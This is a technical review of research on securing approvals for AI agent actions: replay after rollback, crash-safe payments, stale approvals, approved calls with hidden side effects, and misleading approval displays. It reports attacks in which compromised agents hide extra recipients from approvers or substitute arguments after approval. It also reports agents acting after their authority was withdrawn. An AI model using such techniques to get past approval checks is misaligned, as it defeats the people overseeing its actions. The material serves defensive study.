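Agent frameworks often save the state of a run so that the run can pause for approval and resume later. If the record that an approval has been used is part of that state, restoring an earlier copy erases the record. Kodathala and colleagues found that five of the runtimes they audited could execute an approved action twice in this way: the OpenAI Agents SDK, LangGraph, Google ADK, Agno and Pydantic AI. Approvals in these runtimes had no nonce or expiry of their own. The approval gates in CrewAI and AutoGen did not have this flaw because they request approval again before every call.

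The OpenAI Agents SDK is on this list even though it won't resume a run with altered arguments, so tying an approval to an action doesn't make the approval single-use. Agno has partly fixed the problem. Versions 3.0.9 and 3.0.10 executed a repeated call even without a rollback, while version 3.1.3 did so only after a rollback. These are the runtimes' default behaviours, and a team can avoid the problem by storing approvals separately with a nonce.

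A rollback doesn't require an attacker, because some frameworks restore the last saved state automatically after a crash. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a coding agent and a simulated bank that recognised duplicate payments by their reference number. All 10 runs with a restore paid twice, and none of the 10 without one did. The bank's check failed because the model wrote a new reference number for each payment. Setting the model to its most predictable mode wouldn't reliably help, since small rounding differences in the hardware can still change its output.

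Another test restored an agent to a point where it still held an approval that it had since used. A service that checked only the signature accepted the approval both times, while one that kept its own record of used approvals rejected the second use. The record therefore has to be stored where restoring the agent doesn't affect it.

The executor's own database can also revert to an earlier state. Zheng and colleagues cite a bug report for Vault, a program that stores passwords and keys, in which a single-use token reappeared after someone restored the database from a backup. A simple precaution is for the executor to refuse every approval issued before the restore and ask the validator again.

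### A crash in the middle of the payment

Suppose the executor has checked the approval for supplier A and must still record the nonce as spent and tell the bank to pay. If it records the nonce first and crashes before paying, supplier A gets nothing, and the restarted executor refuses the approval as already used. If it pays first and crashes before recording the nonce, the nonce still looks unspent, so a retry pays supplier A another 4,200 dollars.

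Neither order is safe in every case, because the executor's database and the bank can't update in one transaction. Without further protection, recording first is usually better for payments, since a missing payment needs only a new approval, while a duplicate has to be recovered from the supplier. Even without a crash, the executor can't tell whether the bank has paid if the bank's reply gets lost.

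Durable storage and idempotency keys solve different parts of the problem. Durable storage keeps the executor's record through a crash. An idempotency key is a label sent with the request that lets the bank recognise a repeat and return the first result instead of paying again.

| What the executor has | What happens after a crash |
|---|---|
| Neither | It has no record of the attempt and may pay again |
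| Durable record only | The record shows that a payment began, but not whether the bank made it |
| Idempotency key only, kept in memory | The key is lost, and a retry with a new key looks like a new payment |
| Both | It retries with the same key, and the bank pays once |

Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, combine them in a design called CapLease. Applied to the invoice, it works as follows:

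1. The system stores a durable record of the approved payment, in the state "issued".
2. Before calling the bank, the executor changes the state to "prepared" in one atomic step and fixes the key k = H(ν ‖ j ‖ tool). Here ν is the record's permanent identifier, and j numbers the permitted uses, of which this payment has only one.
3. The executor sends the payment to the bank with k.
4. The bank returns a receipt containing k, and the executor changes the state to "committed".

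If the executor crashes before step 3, it finds a prepared payment when it restarts and sends it with the key k. The bank hasn't seen k, so it pays. If the crash comes after step 3, the executor does the same, but the bank recognises k and returns the earlier receipt. The key comes from the stored record, so a model can't change the key by writing a new reference number.

Xu and colleagues stopped and restarted the program in 12,000 test runs, covering twelve points of failure. They found no duplicate effects when the receiving service honoured the key, but duplicates appeared when it ignored the key. The guarantee therefore depends on the bank as well as the executor, and lasts only as long as the bank keeps a record of the key. The three state changes took 0.92 milliseconds on average.

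Not every service accepts such keys. *AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) treats an unanswered request to a service that doesn't as uncertain. The approval stays spent, and the system neither retries nor issues a replacement automatically. For services with suitable guarantees, it allows a replacement only with evidence that the first request had no effect, and only after blocking its later delivery. Without the block, the first request could arrive after the replacement, and both would go through.

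All 210 trials testing the assumptions about one real provider, the payment company Stripe, had the expected result. Another 10 runs with crashes and recovery on Stripe produced no duplicates. Ten runs is a small sample for a rare kind of failure, but the results show that an existing payment service can supply what the design needs.

The problem does not arise if the action only changes a record in the executor's own database. The executor can then make the change and mark the approval as used in a single transaction, so a crash cannot leave one done without the other. AID-Guard has a separate mode for this.

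### A second approval for the same payment

A payment can also be made twice without anyone reusing an approval. Suppose the bank pays supplier A but the agent never receives the bank's reply, so it proposes the payment again. The validator finds that the proposal matches the purchase order and issues a new approval with a new nonce. Supplier A then receives 8,400 dollars in total, although each approval was used only once.

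Xu and colleagues call this semantic replay. To see how often agents would cause it, they gave three families of models 282 high-risk actions and made the outcome of each uncertain in four ways. The agents proposed an equivalent action again in 39.8% of 10,152 runs. The rate was 58% when the acknowledgement was lost, 46% after a timeout, 31% after an ambiguous result and 24% after delegation or a restart. Every run contained a deliberate fault, so the figures show that retrying is common after one, but not how often it happens in ordinary use.

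CapLease prevents the second approval by keeping one record for each combination of action and user confirmation. A repeated request returns the existing record and grants no new permission to spend. Someone who wants to pay the same amount twice has to confirm twice. A validator that is a program has no user confirmation, so it needs another way to recognise a repeated request. For the invoice, it could record that it has already approved a payment for INV_42.

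In 282 test workflows, a design with single-use approvals, each for one exact operation, blocked every reuse of an approval but accepted a fresh approval every time. CapLease blocked both. An ordinary server that kept the same records did as well as CapLease, although it sent the executor only a reference to the record instead of a signed description of the permission. The protection therefore comes from the stored record, not from a more elaborate token.

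The system also has to recognise a repeated call when the agent writes it differently. Encoding rules specific to each tool reduced the share of equivalent calls the system missed from 13.9% to 0.9%. It mistook none of the 324 pairs of calls with different effects for repeats.

### Tying an approval to the facts behind it

None of this helps with the order cancelled at 10:05, because the executor hasn't yet paid and the validator has approved only once. Santos-Grueiro reviewed 17 security advisories for agent products and found five in which an approval stayed valid after a relevant change. In one, the product ran a script that somebody had rewritten after the user approved running it. In another, the operator tightened the policy while an approved action was waiting in a queue.

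The validator can guard against such changes by including a hash of the facts it relied on. For the invoice this might be

s = H(C(order status, order amount, supplier record, invoice version))

The executor reads the same facts again from a trusted source, computes their hash and refuses the payment if the hash differs from s. The cancellation changes the order status from "open" to "cancelled", so the hashes no longer match.

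*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) uses this method in a system that charges each action against a fixed risk budget. The approval token contains a hash of the data that the system read when it priced the action. If the data have changed, the system must price the action again, pass it to a person or substitute a safer action, such as saving a draft. The data need a canonical encoding, just as the action does. Chen sorts tables, rows and columns, rounds decimals to six places and writes all times in one time zone.

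Choosing which facts to hash is harder than hashing them. If the hash leaves out the order status, the executor won't detect a cancellation. If it covers the entire purchasing database, any unrelated order will invalidate the approval. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, version counters covering a whole service blocked nine harmless actions that narrower checks allowed.

Even a narrow check can cause refusals when many requests concern the same record. Santos-Grueiro sent groups of sixteen simultaneous requests to change one record, all approved for its current version. Only one in each group succeeded, because it changed the version and invalidated the other fifteen approvals. A company that tied each payment to its current bank balance would have the same problem.

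### Checking authority at the moment of commitment

A hash of the facts can still be out of date by the time the action runs. The executor might find the order open, but the manager might then cancel it a few milliseconds before the payment goes out. The hash also won't show that an approval was withdrawn if the underlying facts are unchanged, as in the deployment example.

Santos-Grueiro proposes commit-time authorisation, which performs the decisive check and the effect in one indivisible step. At that moment the approval must still be in force and match the exact request, and the facts behind it must be current. Any steps it depends on must be complete, and the route by which the request arrived must still be permitted.

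A single approval has to meet all these conditions. Suppose the validator approves version 3 of the invoice. The supplier then sends version 4, and the validator approves that too but later withdraws the second approval. A program that checked each condition separately could find that the first approval is still in force and that the second matches the current version, and then pay an invoice that no valid approval covers. Putting the invoice version inside the approved hash prevents this. Santos-Grueiro found such combinations only in cases constructed to test for them.

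A single step is easy when one database holds both the approval and the record to be changed. When they belong to different services, the approval service can check that the approval still stands and issue a reservation, a short-lived, single-use permission for the exact action. The service that changes the record uses up the reservation in the same transaction as the change.

Santos-Grueiro compared this with simpler checks in 300 requests to change a ticket, where a separate service held the approvals:

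| What happened to the approval | No check | Ticket version only | Both services checked beforehand | Reservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still valid | Applied | Applied | Applied | Applied |
| Withdrawn before the check | Wrongly applied | Wrongly applied | Refused | Refused |
| Withdrawn after the check | Wrongly applied | Wrongly applied | Wrongly applied | Refused |
| Replaced by another valid approval | Applied | Applied | Applied | Applied |

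The reservation also has a gap, because it remains valid until it expires even if the owner withdraws the original approval. If its lifetime is τ and each service's clock is within ε of the correct time, the action can happen up to τ + 2ε after the reservation was issued. Every withdrawal in these 300 requests came before the reservation was issued, so they didn't test this gap.

A shorter lifetime narrows the gap but can make legitimate actions fail. When sixteen workers shared one client program, the typical delay between receiving a reservation and using it was 342 milliseconds, and almost nothing finished within a 100-millisecond lifetime. Giving each worker its own program cut the delay to about 21 milliseconds, and more than 95% of requests to separate records then finished in time.

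An outside bank won't normally check a company's purchase orders or accept its reservations, so the company's last chance to check is just before it sends the payment. AID-Guard makes this check in the transaction that records the attempt. Withdrawing the approval before that transaction stops the payment, while withdrawing it later prevents further payments but doesn't recall the one already sent.

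Santos-Grueiro tested five models on tasks whose instructions allowed a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. In each run, the owner altered the approval or one of its conditions partway through. With no signal and no protective check, Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed the task without authority in 30 of 36 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 25. These figures partly reflect missing information, because in 22 of the 36 runs the agent had no way to see the owner's alteration. After an explicit notice, the counts fell to 0 and 1, respectively.

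A tool for checking the status helped only the models that used it. After the change, GPT-5.6 Sol used it in 34 runs, and its unauthorised completions fell to 2. Sonnet 5.5 used it in 12 runs and still had 22 unauthorised completions.

Better judgement can't help if the change comes after the model's last turn. In tests with the approval feature of LangChain, a popular framework, the model requested an action, a person approved it, and the framework ran it without consulting the model or checking again. It ran all 28 actions that had lost their authority in the meantime, but none of them when the check at commitment was in place.

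A refusal need not end the task. In another test, coding agents had to fix software bugs and publish the results, but the owner silently withdrew permission to publish to the live system. A service that checked only the code's version still published there all 12 changes from the three strongest models, all of which passed their software tests. With the approval check, the service published none to the live system. In 11 of the 12 runs with this check, the agent instead published to a staging area for which it had separate permission, as its instructions suggested.

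The check adds little delay. Santos-Grueiro's software took between 0.17 and 0.63 milliseconds longer to make the approval decision than a simpler program that enforced the same rules. Proofs checked by the program Lean show that every action in the model has a complete, valid approval when it commits, provided that no action bypasses the check. The proofs don't cover recovery from crashes, so an executor that calls an outside bank still needs the durable record and the idempotency key.

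## When the approved call and its effects differ

The guarantee behind an approval depends on actions with different effects having different encodings. A bank payment can come close to meeting this condition, because the account, amount and currency largely determine what the bank will do. A command that runs a program usually can't, because its effect also depends on files, settings and other programs that the command doesn't contain. The executor can therefore run exactly the approved command and still do something the validator never considered.

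### What an approval can fix

Suppose the agent pays suppliers by running `upload payments.csv`, which sends a file of payments to the bank. The file contains one payment, the $4,200 for supplier A. The validator could approve the session, the upload tool, the full command, the exact bytes of the file, or the resulting payment.

| What the approval fixes | A change the executor detects | A change it misses |
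|---|---|---|
| Session | Someone presents the approval in another employee's session | The agent runs a different command in the same session |
| Tool name | The agent calls the email tool instead | The agent uploads a different file |
| Full call | The command names a different file | Someone adds a payment to `payments.csv` |
| Exact bytes of the file | The file contains an added payment | A changed setting makes the program send the file twice |
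| Resulting effect | The bank would receive two payments instead of one | The program also copies the file somewhere the executor doesn't observe |

One approval can fix several of these at once. SecureClaw and ASU, for example, both fix the session as well as the full call.

Approval rules based on tool names can also fail because two tools can have the same effect. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a rule that requires approval before an agent emails anyone outside the company. The agent can reach the same person by adding them to a meeting, which makes the calendar send an invitation. The paper proposes attaching the rule to the ability to send information outside the company, whichever tool provides it. Someone then has to work out which abilities each tool has, including easily overlooked ones such as the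 calendar's invitations.

Many agent frameworks don't even reliably bind an approval to the full call. In the audit by Kodathala and colleagues, only three of eight designs resisted both a person who could resume a paused run and a person who could edit its saved state. The three were the OpenAI Agents SDK, AutoGen's approval step for running code, and the Python software for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. Google ADK passed partially, because it resisted all five mismatched confirmations that arrived through its normal interface, but anyone able to edit the stored session could still substitute arguments.

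Pydantic AI and CrewAI also failed, along with LangGraph and Agno. Pydantic AI takes the arguments from a message history that the caller supplies. CrewAI lets one piece of code change arguments that another has already approved, a gap the researchers rated as minor. The substitution still worked in Agno 3.1.3, although an earlier report had listed only versions up to 3.0.9 as affected.

A pass in this audit means that the approved arguments are the ones that run. It doesn't cover what those arguments cause.

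### A commit that took in an extra file

In *Approval Laundering*, Wang (2026) tested this in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using ordinary tasks with no attacker or planted instructions. Each test gave the agent a specific permission and set up the computer so that one marked file or action lay outside it. A small program logged every tool call just before it ran.

One test used Git, which records successive versions of a project's files, called commits. The agent had permission to run exactly `git commit -m "wip"`. The project's hook, a script that Git runs automatically before each commit, added every changed file to the commit. Those files included some scratch notes that nobody had meant to commit.

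The commit contained the notes in 9 of 20 runs. In eight of those, the agent ran the approved command unchanged, and in the ninth it only added a harmless status check at the end. In ten other runs, the agent tried a narrower, more careful command, such as one that committed only the source file, but Claude Code refused it because the text didn't match the permission. In the remaining run, the agent didn't try to commit.

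Wang installed the hook for the test, so the 45% doesn't estimate how often this happens in real projects. The figure is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 26% to 66%, and the runs weren't fully independent, since each started with plugins and a summary of an earlier session from the same computer. The mechanism is clearer than the rate, because nothing in the permission check responded to the hook.

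It is also debatable whether the commit was unauthorised, because a developer who approves a commit in a project with such a hook has arguably approved whatever the hook does. Wang adopted a rule instead of asking developers what they thought they were approving. Under this rule, an approval covers what its text names or directly produces, but not the marked file if the agent reaches it through something the text doesn't mention. Under a broader reading, the commit would count as authorised, but a validator that saw only the command still could not have checked the notes.

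### Why checking the call can't reveal this

Wang's definition of a mismatch separates two cases. Let G be the approval and c the call that the agent makes. Let σ be the state of the computer when the call runs, including its hooks, its settings and the programs that command names refer to. E(c, σ) is everything that then happens, and Perm(c) is the set of effects that G permits for that call. There is a mismatch if c runs without a new approval and either

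c is not a call that G covers, or E(c, σ) ⊄ Perm(c)

A delegated call falls under the first case because the agent making it is not the one named in G. The commit usually falls under the second because the call itself was approved, but its effect exceeds what was approved.

A check that examines only c must give the same answer whatever σ is, so it can't distinguish a project with the hook from one without it. If it accepts the commit, the notes go in when the hook is present. If it refuses, it also blocks the harmless commit in the project without the hook. Hashing or signing c doesn't help, because the hash is the same in both projects.

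### What the keyed token fixed

Wang also built an approval token, a keyed tag over seven fields:

token = HMAC(k, person, agent, session, tool, hash of arguments, scope, expiry)

The scope is the pattern of commands that the approval allows. An earlier design left out the agent and the session, so a helper agent reusing the main agent's approval would have produced the same tag. Wang tested the final version by passing the calls from 118 recorded runs through the new check. The table gives the number of runs with a mismatch.

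| Class | What the test looked for | Without the token | With the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation | A helper agent uses the main agent's approval | 18 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| Temporal | A saved approval works in a later session | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Argument | The approved commit includes the notes | 9 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Scope | The approved test command reads a file that the approval doesn't name | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
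| Tool (a different tool) | Permission to fetch pages from one website lets the agent reach another address from the command line | 0 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| Tool (the same name) | An approved command name leads to a different program | 20 of 20 | Not tested |
| Semantic | The description of a command omits the file it touches | 2 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

The token stopped the delegated calls and the calls from another session because a field had changed in each. It also stopped the commit with the added status check, because it required the exact approved text, while Claude Code had allowed an addition. The other eight commits matched in every field, so the token let them through. The scope test failed for the same reason. The agent ran the approved test command, which started a script that read the extra file.

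The session result is narrower than the table suggests because Wang never followed a real approval from one session into another. Claude Code's saved permissions don't record a session, so Wang compared each call with an invented earlier call. The test shows only that the token rejects a session mismatch.

Six live runs, three for delegation and three for the session mismatch, gave the same result. None of the six agents finished its task after the refusal. These runs don't establish how much the token hinders agents from finishing tasks, because the main agent in the delegation test was told not to run the script itself, and the agent in the session test could have read the file with a tool that the token didn't guard. Wang didn't test whether the token would allow a legitimate handover to another agent while refusing an unauthorised one.

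A live run of the commit test shows the limitation. Of the agent's six commands, the token check refused the five meant to inspect files or earlier work and allowed the approved commit, which again contained the notes.

The same-name test used `cat`, a standard command for displaying a file. The agent had permission to use it, but on the prepared computer the name pointed to a different program, which also changed a file. In one run the model noted that writing with a read-only permission would be a back door and declined to write anything, but the substituted program had already changed the file when the model used it to read. Wang expects the token to miss such cases because the call contains only the command's name.

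The prototype also left its secret key in a file that the agent's own user account could read. Wang didn't test whether an agent would find and use the key, but a compromised agent could have used it to create its own approvals.

### Hashing the file as well as the request

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* reports a simpler version of the problem in its own system. The agent submitted a structured statement of what it intended to do and a file to run. The first version hashed only the statement, so the agent could change the file after approval. The paper's tests included seven such changes, two of which deleted a decoy file. In the corrected version, the policy gate hashes the file when it approves the action, and both the gate and the executor check that hash before the file runs. None of the seven changed files ran in this version.

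In the main benchmark, adding the executor's check raised the block rate for 31 attacks on the approval itself from 61.3% to 90.3%. The success rate of a separate group of 117 attacks, which used unusual forms of dangerous commands to get past the rules, stayed at 30.8%. This was expected because nobody had changed those commands after approval.

Hashing a file takes little computation, but an approval tied to the hash is lost whenever the file changes. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for running agents in which only a person can approve a Makefile, a file of instructions for building software. The approval is a hash of the bytes that the person read. This is easy to understand and enforce, but even correcting a spelling mistake in a comment means asking for approval again.

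The executor also has to run the same bytes it hashed. If it checks a file in the agent's folder and then runs it from there, the agent may be able to change the file in between. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, studied this kind of weakness in agents. On a benchmark of 66 tasks, combining rewritten prompts, monitoring for changes, and merging the check and use steps into one tool cut the share of executed runs with the weakness only from 12% to 8%. For a single file, the executor can do better by copying it to storage the agent can't write to, then hashing and running the copy.

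A script may also call other scripts, read settings and start other programs. An approval that covered all of these would need a hash of each one, and a routine software update would then invalidate the approval.

Even that wouldn't have kept the notes out of the commit, because the hook was in place before the approval and never changed. A hash shows that a file hasn't changed, but the validator still has to find out what the file does. Wang concludes that someone must examine the effects of existing hooks and scripts before approving the command, but leaves open how to do so reliably.

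### Restricting what a call can contain

A closed argument schema, like ASU's lists of permitted arguments, also makes a call's effect easier to predict. For example, it prevents an agent from adding a second recipient in a field that nobody thought to check. When the executor runs on the gateway's machine, Kodathala and colleagues also have the gateway follow symbolic links (file names that point to other files), so that the approval covers the file the link leads to. ASU takes shell commands as a list of separate arguments instead of one string, and always requires approval for tools that have no schema.

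A schema limits side effects only if the tool behind it is narrow. A company could replace the general Git command with a tool that takes a list of files, commits only those and runs no hooks. That would keep the notes out, but developers often use hooks to test code before a commit, and the company would lose those tests too. If a tool accepts a free-form script as an argument, a closed schema puts almost no limit on what the script can do.

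A correctly formed call can still be unsafe. Santos-Grueiro compared several checks on six unsafe actions by a simulated coding agent, and checking only the schema allowed all six.

Writing the rules takes considerable work. The policies Santos-Grueiro evaluated covered 24 kinds of action with 149 fields, and 19 of the payloads could change what a system did. A first review found 18 problems, nine of them severe. They included payloads with effects that the policy did not cover and permissions that applied to too many fields. The revised policies fixed these problems, but a company that writes its own policies would need a similar review.

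Strict comparison of calls can also reject harmless ones. *DelegationBench* (2026), a benchmark of when agents should ask before acting, uses a strict rule to decide whether an agent has made the proposed call. The rule rejected 477 of 1,133 calls to the right tool, and a human review found that many of the false rejections came from agents writing the same thing differently. This rule only scores a benchmark, but an executor that made an agent write out its approved call again would have the same problem. ASU avoids it by running the stored call.

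### Approving the effect itself

In *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, Santos-Grueiro goes further and ties the approval to a predicted effect. A program called an adapter works out what the receiving system, in its current state, will do with a payload, and the approval specifies that result. Santos-Grueiro calls this an exact-effect commitment.

For a change to a software project, the commitment contains the starting version, the path of each file, its old and new contents, and any changes to its name or permissions. Applying the same change to another starting version would need a new approval. For a database command, the commitment fixes the parsed command and its parameters, the structure of the database, the role that runs the command and the data it may write.

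For a shell command, the commitment fixes the arguments, working folder and environment settings, along with limits on files, network access and other programs. This is weaker than committing to the specific changes the command will make, but nobody can work out in advance what an arbitrary program will do.

In the Git example, the approved change would include the source file and leave out the notes. The adapter would have to take the hook into account, or make the commit itself without running the hook. Otherwise the prediction would be wrong in the same way as the developer's.

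Of the 400 trials that Santos-Grueiro ran with coding agents, 169 ended without a safely completed task. In 73 of these the system couldn't parse the model's output, in 61 it didn't authorise the effect, and in 35 the authorised change ran but didn't complete the task. The 61 refusals are the most direct sign of how often the method might block useful work, although the totals don't show how many of the refused changes would have been harmless. The method also relies on complete mediation and on good adapters, because the system will make exactly the change an adapter approves, even if that change is harmful.

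Where the receiving system can undo its work, the executor can observe the effect instead of predicting it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Approved Actions*, do this with a system called EffectMatch. Their example is an agent that marks invoice 4711 as paid in a database:

1. The application approves a set of changes, A. Here A contains one change, the status of invoice 4711 from "pending" to "paid".
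2. EffectMatch runs the agent's command inside a database transaction and holds the transaction open, so that the database can still undo everything.
3. It records every write that results, including those made by triggers, which are rules that make a database act automatically when data change. These writes form the set E.
4. It makes the changes permanent only if the record is complete and E = A.

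In the example, a trigger also adds a notification that nobody approved. E then has one more element than A, so the database undoes both writes and the invoice stays pending.

Zhang and colleagues tested three database tasks in which the submitted command stayed the same but triggers added a write, removed a row or altered a value. A rule that inspected only the command accepted all 27 runs with a wrong result, while EffectMatch accepted none. Both methods accepted all nine correct runs.

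Comparing effects can also allow work that a simpler safeguard would block. In twelve business tasks, the researchers repeated some of the agent's calls. The repetition changed the result in 9 of 36 runs. EffectMatch rejected those nine and accepted the other 27. A safeguard that rejected any run in which a tool reported an error accepted all nine wrong results and blocked twelve correct ones.

The main drawback of EffectMatch is that somebody has to know the correct result beforehand. The researchers worked it out independently for only fifteen tasks, using the request, the starting data and the business rules. For a larger test with 206 tasks, they took the expected result from an earlier correct run, which a company wouldn't have for a new request. EffectMatch also locks the relevant tables until its check is finished, so other work on them has to wait. It can compare only the changes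 it observes, so it won't start if lasting changes could be made to the database in a way that it can neither record nor block.

Most outside services don't let a customer pause an action and inspect it before it takes effect. If EffectMatch controls the only route to such a service and the service recognises repeated requests, EffectMatch builds the request itself from the approved result, so the agent can't add anything. It then reads back what happened. With less control, it can only restrict the requests that pass through it and examine whatever evidence the service provides. In both cases, EffectMatch may detect an unapproved effect only after it has happened. It can then stop the steps that depend on that effect, but it can't recall a payment that the bank has already made.

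### Limiting effects with a sandbox

A sandbox restricts what a running program can reach, without checking whether the program's effects match what was approved. This makes it useful for programs whose effects nobody has predicted. For example, a hook that tried to send the project's files to another computer would fail in a sandbox without network access. Eisenach and colleagues run sandboxed shell commands without a network. They also cut off the network for any step that can read private source code, and for every later step in the same plan.

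The sandbox in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* stopped many of the disguised commands that had passed the hash check. But it also blocked 6 of 54 legitimate tasks (11.1%), while the policy gate alone blocked none. The policy allowed the agent to write in its workspace and the computer's temporary area, but the sandbox allowed writing only in the working folder.

The sandbox blocked writes outside the workspace on every drive, but it blocked deletions outside the workspace only on the drive that held it. In one test, a command deleted a decoy file on another drive without producing an error. The main benchmark used a simplified model of the sandbox in which blocking writes also blocked deletions, so this gap appeared only when the commands were actually run.

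A sandbox doesn't protect anything inside its boundary. The scratch notes were in the project folder, where the agent was supposed to work, so a sandbox would have allowed the commit. The remaining option is to undo the damage. L3M saves a file's contents before an agent changes them, and can return a project to its state before a commit. But if the agent has already sent the commit to another computer, L3M can't take it back, and other people may have read the notes.

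## What the validator is shown

The validator decides whether to approve an action from a description of it, but its key signs a hash of the action. If the description is wrong, the approval can pass every cryptographic check and still authorise something the validator did not intend. When the validator is a person, other software supplies the description and may display one payment while the person's key signs the hash of another.

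### Seeing what one signs

Researchers on digital signatures have called the missing property "what you see is what you sign" since the late 1990s. Josang and Alfayyadh point out in *Robust WYSIWYS* that a signature's security depends on the machine running the signing software as well as on the algorithm. A faulty machine can make people liable for things they didn't agree to, or release them from things they did agree to. Scheibelhofer's *What You See Is What You Sign* describes a trustworthy display for both signing and verifying documents, since whoever checks a signature later also needs to see what the signer agreed to.

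European payment law has a similar requirement, called dynamic linking, for online payments that a bank must confirm with strong customer authentication, meaning at least two independent proofs of identity. Article 5 of a 2018 EU regulation, in the chapter *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, requires the payment provider to make the payer aware of the amount and the payee. The authentication code must be specific to both, and any change to either must invalidate it. The provider must also protect the integrity of the information it displays to the payer. An ordinary login code wouldn't satisfy this rule, because the same code could confirm any payment.

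The rule protects fewer details than an approval that contains a hash of the whole request. If a customer approves several payments at once, the code must be specific to the total and to the payees. Moving money from one listed payee to another would change a hash of the whole batch, but not the total or the list of payees. The EU is replacing the law behind this rule. According to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026), the European Parliament has yet to hold its final vote, and most of the new provisions won't apply until late 2028 or 2029.

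### The Bybit theft

In February 2025, thieves took about 1.5 billion dollars in cryptocurrency from Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai. The FBI (2025) attributes the theft to North Korea. According to the Oman Observer's *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025), reprinted from the New York Times, the chief executive, Ben Zhou, and two other executives had to sign off on the transfer. Zhou thought he was approving a routine move between company accounts, but he was handing control of an account to the thieves.

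The attackers had compromised the computer of a developer at Safe, which supplied Bybit's wallet software. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* explains that they altered the web page on which the executives reviewed transactions, so that it displayed a legitimate transfer while the signing device received a different transaction. Bybit said the attack "masked the signing interface", as quoted in *North Korean Hackers Steal $1.5B in Cryptocurrency* (Schneier, 2025). Bybit also reported that two outside firms found no sign that its own infrastructure had been compromised. The attackers apparently didn't need to steal the signing keys, because the people who held them signed the transaction.

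The executives used hardware devices that offered a second view of the transaction. An analyst quoted by Communications of the ACM said they approved it without checking the full details there. Zhou explained why checking was hard, saying on a live stream that the view "doesn't exactly show the destination; it shows a lot of code", American Banker reported. Both accounts can be true. A separate display helps only if the attacker can't alter it and the signer can understand it. Requiring three signatures didn't help either, presumably because all three executives relied on the same altered page.

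Bybit also had an automated system that looked for suspicious withdrawals. A security researcher at Check Point, quoted in the same article, said that such systems look for unusual patterns and that a transaction an attacker obtains by deception may look normal.

### Descriptions written by the agent

The Bybit attackers had to break into a software supplier to control what the signers saw, but an agent that writes its own approval requests already has that control. In an example from Kodathala and colleagues, a user asks an agent to email a report to their boss. A compromised agent adds a blind copy to an outside address, but asks for approval only to send the report to the boss. The request leaves out the extra recipient, so it exactly matches what the user asked for.

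In ASU, the gateway by Kodathala and colleagues, trusted code builds an approval card from the stored request instead of using the agent's description, so both recipients appear in the card's title. The researchers gave both versions to 15 language models. All 15 approved the email when they read the agent's description and refused it when they read the card.

Different actions need to produce different cards, just as they need to produce different encodings. A card built from the real request can still fail to do this. Kodathala and colleagues found this failure in the form prompts of the Python software for the Model Context Protocol. A payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another produced identical prompts, and both ran after the approver accepted. The protocol's specification already directs sensitive requests to a different mode. The sample card for Google's Agent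 Payments Protocol has a milder form of the problem. It displays the payee's name, but the signed permission identifies the payee by a separate code, so two payees with the same name look alike.

ASU's card follows several rules to keep actions distinguishable:

- It makes invisible characters visible and shortens long values, with a control to expand them.
- It lists every recipient, account and file path in the title.
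- It keeps names chosen by the agent apart from its own labels, so the agent can't create a field that looks like a security check.
- It puts the agent's explanation in a closed box marked as untrusted.

Kodathala and colleagues audited ten agent runtimes and found that only OpenClaw came with a card that reveals invisible characters and limits text length.

### Testing the two kinds of display

Kodathala and colleagues measured the effect of the display using 609 pairs of user tasks and attacks from AgentDojo. They replayed the benchmark's correct calls and inserted the attacker's calls just before the last important step. In the main test, the agent always claimed to be making the call the user wanted. A simulated approver compared whatever it saw with the user's task.

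Attacks succeeded 54% of the time when the approver read the agent's description (95% confidence interval 42% to 65%) and 3% of the time when it read the trusted card (0% to 11%). The attacks that succeeded with the trusted card were all actions that the policy allowed without approval, such as fetching a web page, so nothing shown to the approver could have stopped them.

The 3% is a best case because this approver never overlooked a difference on the card. Kodathala and colleagues also simulated an approver that believed the agent's text whenever it was on the screen. With that approver, attacks succeeded 54% of the time, the same as without the card. Removing the agent's explanation from the card reduced this to 5%. The formal proofs about ASU assume that the person decides from the trusted part of the card, and the 54% is how often attacks succeeded in the simulation when that assumption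 failed.

Another comparison, relevant to the European rule, used a card that displayed only the payee and the amount, although the approval still covered every detail. This short card left out details such as an email's subject, text and extra recipients. When the agent's description was honest and the approver overlooked some differences, attacks succeeded 20% of the time with the short card and 6% with the full one. The researchers chose how often the approver overlooked each kind of difference, so the direction of this result is more reliable than its size.

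No people took part in these tests. The simulations show what a display lets an attentive approver do, but not how attentive a tired finance manager would be.

### Language models as approvers

Some agents already send approval requests to a language model instead of a person, so Kodathala and colleagues could test the kind of approver used in practice. They tested 15 models from nine companies on 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests. Each model saw every request in three forms: the agent's description, the trusted card, and the card without the agent's explanation. With repeats, this produced 6,120 decisions.

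The models refused 30% of the attacks when they read the agent's description and 98% when they read the card. Rates for individual models ranged from 13% to 52% with the description and from 90% to 100% with the card, so improving the display helped far more than choosing a better model.

The description's effect depended on what it left out. When the attack was a hidden recipient or a false account of the action, the models refused no attacks when shown the description and all of them when shown the card. When the agent used a web address that closely resembled a real one, the models refused 96% of attacks even when shown the description, because the agent had repeated the address there. The card worked least well when the agent openly substituted a plausible value, such as a slightly different recipient, but the models still refused 88% of those attacks.

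The card also made the models refuse 16% of harmless requests, while they refused none when shown the agent's description. Most of these refusals came from a flaw in the test. The researchers had replaced the contents of emails and files with placeholder text, which appeared on the card but not in the description. In 88 of the 103 refusals, the model objected that the agent was about to send a placeholder instead of the report. Without those refusals, the rate would have been 2%. The flaw explains little of the card's success against attacks. If every attack refusal that mentioned a placeholder were counted as an approval, the models would still have refused 92% of attacks.

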